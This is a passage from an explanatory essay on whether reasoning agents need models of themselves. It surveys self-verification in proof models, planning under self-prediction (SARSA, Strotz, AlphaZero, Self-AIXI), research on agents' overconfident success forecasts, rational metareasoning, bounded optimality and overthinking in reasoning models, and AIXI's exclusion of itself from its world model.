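After this training, the model's proofs improved when it could revise them up to seven times, stopping once it gave itself full marks. When it picked the best of 32 attempts by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average. The checker that helped to train the model also graded these tests, so they aren't fully independent, but human experts graded the system's competition results. With far more computation, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024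 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the top human score was 90. For these results, one model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and used the reports to improve the best ones, repeating this for up to 16 rounds.

The checker represents the problem, the proof and what counts as a good proof. Its input contains nothing about the author. When the model that writes proofs assesses its own work, the instructions call the proof "your own solution", but the marking scheme is the same. That model also began as a copy of the checker, which had learned from proofs by an earlier DeepSeek model. The extra reward taught it to grade its own proofs as strictly as the checker did, which is a demanding kind of self-monitoring but needs no self-concept.

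*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes an even closer link between checking and solving. It compares models trained only to check their own solutions with models trained to produce better ones. On six maths benchmarks, the first group solved about as many problems as the second, and sometimes more, while reasoning efficiently. That would make sense if both skills draw on the same knowledge of mathematics.

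### When it helps to know whose work it is

A reasoner has one good reason to keep track of which work is its own. Its approval of that work is weaker evidence that the work is right, because whatever misled it the first time may well mislead it again. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and that a checker approves 95% of the right ones, or 760. A checker with different weaknesses from the solver's might approve only 30% of the wrong answers, or 60, so that 93% of the approved answers are right. A checker that shares the solver's misunderstandings might approve 80% of the wrong answers, or 160, so that only 83% of the approved answers are right, compared with 80% before the check.

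A reasoner that trusted its own approval of its work as much as a stranger's could therefore be about ten points too confident. Someone who knows she wrote a proof can allow for this by asking a colleague to check it or by checking the result in a completely different way. She could instead check everything in two ways, whoever wrote it, but that would waste effort on work that others had already checked.

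Feedback can teach the same caution. DeepSeek's model lost reward whenever it approved a flawed proof of its own, so training pushed it to judge the kinds of proof it tends to write more strictly. A solver that checks only its own work can learn this way how much to trust its approval, without representing whose work it is. If it also checked other people's work, it would do better by telling the two apart.

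## Does planning require predicting one's own later choices?

Planning requires some assumption about one's later choices, because the value of a move now depends on what one does next. Suppose a chess player can give up her queen to force checkmate five moves later. She wins if she finds the follow-up and loses if she doesn't. If a quieter move would win 60% of the time, the sacrifice is better only if her chance of finding the follow-up is above 60%.

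Researchers in reinforcement learning build this into their definition of value. They call an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, π, and define the value of action a in situation s as

Q^π(s, a) = expected reward now + expected value of the next situation if the agent goes on following π

If the player can work out the whole follow-up now and will remember it, she can predict what she will do by analysing the board, without knowing anything about herself. She needs information about herself only if she might later do something other than what looks best to her now.

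### A walk beside a cliff

Random slips are the simplest reason that might happen. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff walk, a program learns to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square in the same row, with a cliff between them. The program loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge.

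The learner explores by picking one of the four directions at random 10% of the time, and otherwise takes the step it rates best. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square beside the edge (0.1 × 1/4), and about a 22% chance of falling somewhere along the ten squares above the cliff. Along the edge, it loses an average of 2.5 points per step to falls, which is more than it loses for the step itself. Walking one row further up adds only two steps, and a single slip from there leaves the learner beside the edge instead of over it.

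Two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, learn different routes. Both store a value for each direction in each square, and after every step they move that value towards a target:

SARSA: R + Q(S′, A′)

Q-learning: R + the highest Q(S′, a) for any direction a

Here R is the reward for the step, S′ is the next square, and A′ is the direction the learner actually takes from there, even if it chose at random.

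Take the first square above the cliff, which is 11 steps from the goal, and suppose the learner will walk perfectly after its next step. Going right is then worth −11, going up or left −13, and going down −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for walking from the start again). Q-learning values the square at −11, since that is the best it could do. SARSA's target averages over what the learner does, slips included:

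0.925 × (−11) + 0.05 × (−13) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −13.7

The learner also slips on later squares, which widens the gap. SARSA learns the longer, safer path. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, sometimes falls off, and scores worse while it is still exploring. If exploration gradually falls to zero, both end up on the shortest path. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on SARSA, gives a similar example in which a robot is near the top of a flight of stairs and the best route may be dangerous while it is still exploring.

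SARSA's values barely qualify as a self-model, much like the lookup table that gave calibrated confidence. They depend on the learner's own future behaviour, but they don't represent whether the learner or the world causes a random move. The squares would have the same values if the learner never slipped and a gust of wind instead pushed it in a random direction 10% of the time.

SARSA doesn't store its rate of random steps separately from its learned values, so if someone switches the random steps off, it has to relearn those values from experience. A learner that stored the rate separately, along with a map of the grid, could change the rate to zero and work out the new route at once.

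### Plans that one won't follow

A planner may also depart from its plan because its preferences change. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Later economists call people naive if they don't foresee the change and sophisticated if they plan around it.

Suppose a report takes an employee four hours if she writes it on Monday, six on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday, when it is due. On any day, she counts that day's hours in full and later hours at half. If she is naive, she plans on Monday to write it on Tuesday, because six hours then count as only three. On Tuesday, the six hours count in full and Wednesday's ten count as five, so she waits again and spends ten hours on Wednesday. If she is sophisticated, she predicts on Monday that she wouldn't write the report on Tuesday. She therefore compares four hours now with ten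 on Wednesday, which count as five, and writes it on Monday, spending six fewer hours than if she were naive.

Accurate self-prediction can also do harm, as Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine that would give her 5 units of pleasure on Monday, 8 on Tuesday or 14 on Wednesday, and she values pleasure on any later day at half. On Tuesday she would drink it, since 8 is more than half of 14. If she is naive, she expects on Monday to hold out until Wednesday, so she waits, then drinks it on Tuesday and gets 8. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on Tuesday, and since 5 is more than half of 8, she drinks it on Monday. Her correct self-model leaves her with 3 fewer units than she would have had if she were naive.

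Strotz's other remedy is to remove the later choice. She could give the bottle to a friend until Wednesday and get the full 14, but she would only think to do this if she expected to give in.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether people should plan around their own failings. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is able to do it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept.

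Jackson and Pargetter think the professor should decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. This view is called actualism. Possibilists, such as Michael Zimmerman, think he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do. They object that actualism lets him use his laziness as an excuse. Actualists reply that if he follows the possibilists' advice, the editor will end up without a review.

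If the aim is good results, the actualist's rule is better. Suppose his review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0. He should accept if his chance of writing it is above 60%, and he needs some self-knowledge to estimate that chance.

A forecast of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. If the professor treats his delay as fixed, he won't try to prevent it, for example by blocking out a week for the review. A good planner would estimate his chance of finishing with and without the blocked-out week, and would accept if the week raised that chance above 60%.

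### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers hold that a person can't predict a choice while she is still deliberating about it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend this view with an argument about bets. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and a friend offers her a bet that pays £10 if she orders tea. She can win by ordering tea, so her willingness to bet shows how much she minds drinking it rather than how likely she thinks she is to order it. Spohn and Levi tie probabilities to betting odds, so they conclude that she has no probability for her own choice. They add that such a probability would be useless, because she should choose by comparing the drinks.

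Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) and Alan Hájek (2016) are among those who reject the view that someone deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her own options. One reply to the betting argument for that view is that even if a bet is a poor way to measure her confidence in what she will choose, she may still have that confidence. If she has ordered coffee on each of the last 500 mornings, the waiter can be almost certain that she will order it again. She knows everything he knows, so it would be strange if she couldn't be almost certain too.

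Even if Spohn and Levi are right, their argument applies only to the choice an agent is making now. Planning depends on later choices, and Professor Procrastinate can predict next month's behaviour while deciding today whether to accept the invitation to review a book.

### How AlphaZero's search stands in for its later play

A chess program can't work out every continuation to the end of the game, so it needs an estimate to stand in for its later play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, gets this estimate from a neural network. For a given position, the network assigns a probability to each move (its policy output) and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win (its value output).

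AlphaZero searches by repeatedly following a line of moves from the current position. At each position s along the way, it picks the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average result of the move in the search so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N(s) and N(s, a) count earlier visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.19. Move B has P = 0.3, 20 visits and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.23. The search tries B next because it has examined B much less. When it reaches a position it hasn't seen, it uses the network's value estimate instead of playing on.

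Training adjusts AlphaZero's policy to match how often its search visited each move, and its value estimate to match how its games against itself ended. The network therefore learns to predict AlphaZero's own choices and results. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes such programs as, in a way, predicting their own improvements. This is self-prediction, but the network represents only pieces and moves, and the search uses the same predictions for the opponent.

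The predictions can be useful without being accurate about the program. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played better when its search took candidate moves from a network trained to imitate people than from a stronger network that had improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) suggests that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. However, a value network trained on the stronger network's games was better at judging positions.

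### Forecasting success on long tasks

Language models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running programs. An agent that could forecast its own success could use those forecasts to decide which tasks to decline and when to ask for help.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could use such forecasts to make money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that forecast its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

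Every model was overconfident and decided roughly rationally given its forecasts, so they all accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits. It became more cautious but barely improved at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. In this experiment, bad forecasts cost the models money by making them choose the wrong contracts, not by making them worse at programming.

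In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 longer software tasks and asked them after each action to forecast again whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models forecast no better than other models.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate run of the same model judge each attempt at 100 software tasks. Judges that saw the finished work gave these average estimates:

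| | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Judges that saw only the task and the existing code were slightly better at telling successes from failures, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking solution may make a judge confident when it would otherwise have considered how hard the task was. Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones.

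Later tests also found overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' confidence averaged 77%, but they went on to succeed only 31% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models' forecasts fell less than their success rates did.

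Agents can overrate their results and still underrate themselves relative to others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes agents that overestimated their scores on average, yet rarely turned down help from a specialist model that was worse at the task than they were. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or they may never have checked how well they would do alone.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on simulated household tasks and rewarded at each step for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. Its calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing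 successful from failed attempts at the same task. Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to decide whether to start one, but deciding whether to abandon an attempt requires knowing how that attempt is going.

Some of that information may already exist inside the models. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success more accurately from the agents' internal activity than from the text the agents produced.

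Unlike these tests, which concern success, Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could predict the choice itself. He told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict what it had said would always avoid repeating it. The models changed their answers only modestly more often than when he told them that their answer had been lost. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both sets of questions, self-prediction that simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, couldn't explain.

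Models that forecast themselves this badly still finish many long tasks, partly because they don't have to commit to a plan at the start. An agent that runs its code after each change can see what went wrong and choose again.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

The best-known ideal agent in theoretical work on self-prediction is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined as an agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible futures, assuming that each later choice will be the best one available. It needs no separate model of its behaviour because it has unlimited computation, which no real computer could provide, and will do what it now calculates to be best.

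Catt and colleagues replaced this search with self-prediction in an agent called Self-AIXI. It keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, each with a weight, and another set about its own policy. For each possible action, it calculates

Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π) Σ w(ν) Q(h, a; π, ν)

where h is the history so far, ω(π) is the weight on policy π, w(ν) is the weight on environment ν, and the last term is the expected reward if both hypotheses are true. It takes the best action and then updates the weights on its policies according to what it did.

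Suppose Self-AIXI can enter a maze or take 0.5 points for staying out. Inside, turning left earns 1 point and turning right earns nothing. The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about itself, that it always turns left and that it turns left 20% of the time. It therefore expects to turn left 60% of the time and enters, because it values entering at 0.6. At the turn, it sees that left is better and turns left. This choice is slightly better than it predicted, so it learns to predict better choices. The weight on "always left" rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and the value of entering rises to about 0.87.

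If staying out were worth 0.7, this agent would never enter and never discover that it would turn left. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that problems like this don't prevent it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the proof's assumptions unjustified. They repair the proof by having the agent occasionally act at random, which guarantees performance close to the best possible in the long run.

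Kim and Lee also define an agent, AIQI, that performs equally close to optimally without an explicit model of its environment or its policy. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, given how it tends to behave. AIQI is in effect an idealised analogue of SARSA, and its predictions also mix facts about itself with facts about the world. Both proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own behaviour. This is hard to arrange because the behaviour depends on the hypotheses, but a theoretical device called a reflective oracle makes it possible.

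An ideal planner that can search every future doesn't need to predict its own choices, but doing so can reduce the computation a more limited planner needs. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI arguably resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

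### Predicting oneself together with the world

Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from its hypotheses about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its agents are embedded, meaning they treat themselves as part of the world they reason about. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and predicts the agent's actions and observations. The agent's own actions can then be evidence about what others will do. An agent that considers simpler universes more likely will tend to expect other agents to resemble it, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

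This matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and its copy each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability q. An evidential reasoner judges each action by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. It expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting. Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 71%). At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

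A causal reasoner judges an action only by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect the twin's, so the causal reasoner treats the probability that the twin cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. The philosopher David Lewis objected in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that evidential reasoners are managing the news. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung disease, and smoking itself were harmless, giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but wouldn't change them. Likewise, cooperating is a sign that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause it to.

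Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential reasoner. Two evidential twins cooperate and get 3 each, while two causal twins defect and get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the cooperators were lucky to have cooperative partners, and that each would have got 5 by defecting. But if the twins are exact copies in identical situations, neither can defect while the other cooperates, so neither can get 5. Philosophers still disagree about whether that settles the matter.

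Neither calculation uses the probability that the agent itself will cooperate, which fits Spohn and Levi's claim that such a probability is useless for choosing. However, q is conditional on the agent's action, and under the usual definition a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. An agent that predicts its own actions therefore can't work out what would follow from cooperating if it is certain that it will defect.

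The agent also has to estimate q. It could use a record of earlier games, for example one showing that the other player matched its choice in 90 of the last 100. If they have never played before, the agent needs to recognise that the other player works in the same way as itself, which requires some knowledge of its own workings. Such knowledge can help a causal reasoner as well. Suppose two copies of an agent have to meet at one of two railway stations and can't communicate. If the agent knows it tends to pick the older station, it can expect to find its copy there.

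## Does deciding how long to think require a model of one's own thinking?

How long a reasoner should think depends on how much further thinking would help, which depends partly on the reasoner itself. But the reasoner doesn't need to know this, because a designer or a training process can build that information into a habit of stopping at a good point. The habit should keep working as long as the tasks and the reasoner stay much the same.

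### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of thinking as a decision, like a move in a game. A step's value is

expected value of the action chosen after thinking − value of the action one would choose now − cost of the time

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 6.5 otherwise. B is worth 8 on average, so a reasoner that has to choose at once should take A. If it could find out what B is worth, it would switch to B one time in five and gain 4, an average gain of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Finding out by thinking subtracts 0.5 from the result, so thinking is worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.3. If B could never be worth more than 10, thinking would be useless however little it subtracted, because it couldn't change the choice.

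The values 10, 14 and 6.5 are facts about the problem. The 0.2 reflects what the reasoner doesn't yet know about B, but it could come from a record of how often such options turn out well. The 0.5 subtracted for thinking depends on both the value of time and the reasoner's speed. For a reasoner half as fast, it would be 1.0, and that reasoner should simply take A.

The example also assumes that thinking always gives the right verdict on B. If the verdict is right only a share r of the time, whether B is good or bad, following it gains

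0.2 × r × 4 − 0.8 × (1 − r) × 3.5 = 3.6r − 2.8

At r = 0.8, the gain from thinking is only 0.08, far less than the loss. Thinking is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.92. The right decision therefore depends on the reasoner's speed and reliability, but not on its identity or how it works.

Russell and Wefald calculate the value of a step from "a model of the base-level problem-solver", the part of the system that does the thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an explicit model of the results of computations. For a game program, it might record how much a position's score usually changes when the program looks one move deeper. Such a model is a narrow kind of self-model. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions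 the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

A partial self-model can be enough to decide how long to think. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a system for medical decisions that used "incomplete characterizations of problem-solving performance" to control its effort.

### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to think also takes time. In the example, thinking has a net value of 0.3. If calculating this value reduces the payoff by 0.4, the reasoner ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had taken A immediately. It might first consider whether the calculation is worth doing, but that takes time too, and so on without end.

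In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a way of deciding. Thorstad notes that each level takes more effort to solve than the last, while the benefits soon diminish. He also notes that people can face this regress without having to represent it in their heads.

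A fixed rule is the simplest way to avoid having to model one's own thinking. A traveller might book the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150 and is within five miles of her conference. This saves her a lot of searching, but she will sometimes reject an excellent $100 room six miles away.

Russell and Wefald avoid this problem with a one-step estimate, which values each computation as if it were the last. The estimate is quick to compute, but it misses computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose finding out about B takes two steps, each with a time penalty of 0.2, and the first reveals nothing by itself. The one-step estimate for the first step is −0.2, so the reasoner stops, although both steps together would gain 0.8 for a total penalty of 0.4. Russell and Wefald showed that treating each computation as the last is untenable in general, but it worked well enough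 to win at Othello.

A reasoner can also learn from experience which computations tend to be useful. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents an algorithm for this, based on the idea that the value of information lies between the one-step estimate and the value of knowing everything. In the two-step example, that range is 0 to 0.8 before any deduction for computation. People seem to have habits for choosing what to compute. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell remarks that human chess players apparently look ahead along only a few dozen lines, and that they don't have to be taught how to ration their thought.

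### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking which program is best instead of which thought is best. A finite machine M can run only a finite set of programs, L. The bounded-optimal program is

the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is how well program l performs on average when it runs on M in the range of environments E. A program that thinks for too long performs badly, so V already includes the cost of thinking. The designer takes the machine's limits into account, and the program doesn't have to reason about them.

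Russell and Subramanian apply this to a machine that reads addresses and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. The letters arrive at unpredictable times. They simulated 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate, and calculated the best sequence in which to run them. When a new letter arrives, the machine sorts the previous one using the answer from the best network that has finished. At six letters a minute, the sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

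One of their smaller examples makes it easier to see what happens to the self-knowledge. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. The same calculation gives the scores for faster and slower machines:

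| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast | Half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast procedure only | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Medium procedure only | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0 |
| Fast, then medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.12 |

Suppose the designer installs only the medium procedure on the original machine. She needs the running times to choose it, but the program doesn't have to contain them. The program can't predict when it will finish or detect that the machine has slowed down, so it has no self-model in the sense that matters here. Her choice does carry information about the hardware, since she would have chosen differently for another machine, and this might count as an implicit model in Conant and Ashby's weak sense. But the program can't use that information. On the slower machine it scores nothing, while a program that measured its own running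 times could switch to the fast procedure.

However, the program in the last row of the table scores at or near the best on all three machines, although it never measures its speed either, so good design can sometimes replace self-knowledge. Russell and Subramanian prove a more general result for programs that run procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In this simple setting, such a program does at least as well on any pattern of deadlines as the best program for that pattern, if its machine is four times as fast and something signals when time is up.

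This works because thinking carries no penalty until the deadline. If there is no deadline and each second subtracts 0.05 from the score, running all three procedures takes 14 seconds and scores 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, while running the slow one alone scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Language models are usually in this position, because every token they write takes time and computation.

Russell and Subramanian also show how accurate the designer's estimates have to be. Suppose a learning algorithm finds the procedures and estimates their quality from experience. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best possible by at most

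ε + 2ε_q

where ε is how far the procedures fall short of the best ones available and ε_q is the largest error in the estimates of their quality. If every estimate is within 0.02, those errors cost at most 0.04. Fairly accurate estimates of the system's abilities are therefore enough for near-optimal performance, at least when the running times are known exactly.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das raises two problems with bounded optimality. The best program depends on which problems the designer expects, and finding it is usually intractable even when she knows them. Real designers and training processes can only approximate that program, and they may prepare a system for the wrong tasks.

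### How reasoning models spend their effort

Reinforcement learning often gives reasoning models poor habits about how long to think. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that think too long about easy questions and give up on promising approaches to hard ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites models that write tens or hundreds of times more than ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain. Some keep thinking after being told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they were given.

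A model can give up early on an approach and still write more. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often.

He et al. sampled many answers to each maths question from three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The length of an answer made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time, or at most 25%. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the model's correct answers, and lower for shorter or longer answers. This is what we would expect from the value of computation, since more thinking can't help much when the answer is already right or out of reach. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the pattern doesn't prove that stopping it earlier would help.

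*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping more directly, by cutting off each chain of thought after every step and making the model answer from what it had written so far. Models often had the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% without reasoning and 52.8% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at its first right answer.

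Only someone with the answer key could stop a model at the point where it has the right answer, so this comparison exaggerates the possible gain. A model that guessed independently among four options at five points would hit the right one at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost a right answer on 24% of free-form questions and only 11% of multiple-choice ones, although lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice. This is good evidence that many of the losses are real. But the early-stopping methods they tested that work without the answer key cut a lot of redundant thinking without preventing these losses.

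A better stopping rule might use the model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Anqi Zhang, Yulin Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from this activity whether each intermediate answer was correct. Its predictions were well calibrated, and using them to decide when to stop cut the number of tokens by 24% without reducing accuracy. The model therefore had information about whether it had finished, but didn't fully use it. Information that a system never uses to control itself isn't yet a self-model, though here a small classifier was enough to make it useful for self-monitoring.

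### Training models to adjust their thinking

Rewarding short answers to prevent overthinking can backfire, as He and colleagues found. They gave a model with four billion weights a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum length. Its answers got shorter at first but later grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers did. When they rewarded longer answers instead, models wrote more, but later in training the extra text seemed to be mostly repetition.

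Their own method sets the reward for length separately for each question. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If, for example, three of the four shortest answers are right but only one of the four longest is, it penalises length on that question. If the longer answers do better, it rewards length, and if there is no difference, it ignores length. This raised accuracy on a 2026 maths contest by up to four percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model with four billion weights also used 37% fewer tokens on average than it had before training.

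This is much like what Russell and Subramanian recommend. The training algorithm measures how the model performs at different lengths, and the finished model keeps the resulting habit but not the measurements. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that models need an explicit system for perceiving how difficult a task is. But He and colleagues improved their models without adding one, though the models may have learned something similar internally.

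Perceiving difficulty doesn't require self-knowledge. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. It wrote least on questions that both it and another model got right, and most on those that both got wrong. It could do this by recognising what is hard for models in general, or by writing at length without direction when it couldn't find the answer.

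### When habits stop working

A reasoning habit that suits one kind of task may not suit another. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. The models may have applied a habit that works better in mathematics, though again they may have written more because they were struggling with the questions.

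A habit can also become outdated when the solver improves. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites evidence that the best length for a chain of thought shrinks as models become more capable. A thinking budget tuned for one model would then make a more capable successor think for too long. Developers can retune the budget or have a separate program set it, but a system that changes while in use may have to adjust its own budget before anyone else does.

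Unfamiliar tools can cause the same problem. Suppose a coding agent has learned to run a project's tests after every edit because they take two seconds. In a new project, the tests take 40 minutes, and a missed mistake takes ten hours to repair later. If the tests catch every mistake, running them saves time on average only when the chance of a mistake is above 40/600, or about 7%. The agent can time the tests, but the chance of a mistake depends on how good the agent is at this kind of edit. An agent as overconfident as those that Kaddour and colleagues tested would probably skip tests that it ought to run.

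## What goes wrong for an agent whose world model leaves it out?

An agent whose world model leaves it out can plan well as long as its actions can't affect the machine it runs on. If they can, it may destroy the machine without predicting any loss, and may see no point in repairing or upgrading it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, because its decision rule is short enough to show exactly what is missing.

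### AIXI's decision rule

At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which

U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The letters a, o and r stand for an action, an observation and a reward, and m is the last step AIXI plans for. Each q is a program that might be running AIXI's world, receiving its actions and returning observations and rewards. U is the computer that runs these programs, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

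The rule is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI keeps the programs that fit everything it has seen so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit of program length halves the weight. It adds up the rewards from now until step m. Each Σ(or) averages over what might come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the highest average total.

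Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the shorter program, pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right button earns nothing. In the longer one, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 3 points. With one step to go, pressing left has an expected value of 0.8 points and pressing right 0.6, so AIXI presses left.

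No agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is therefore the upper limit on one mathematical measure of intelligence, though nobody can build it because the calculation is uncomputable.

Two parts of the rule keep AIXI out of its own world model. The programs take AIXI's actions as input, so they can't describe what produces them. And every later action appears under a "max", so AIXI assumes it will still be choosing the best action at step k + 1, k + 2 and so on. A program can describe in detail a computer with an anvil falling on it, but the anvil can only change later observations and rewards, not AIXI's ability to choose the best action. AIXI is also harder to compute than any of the programs, so, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, it never considers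 a world that contains another AIXI.

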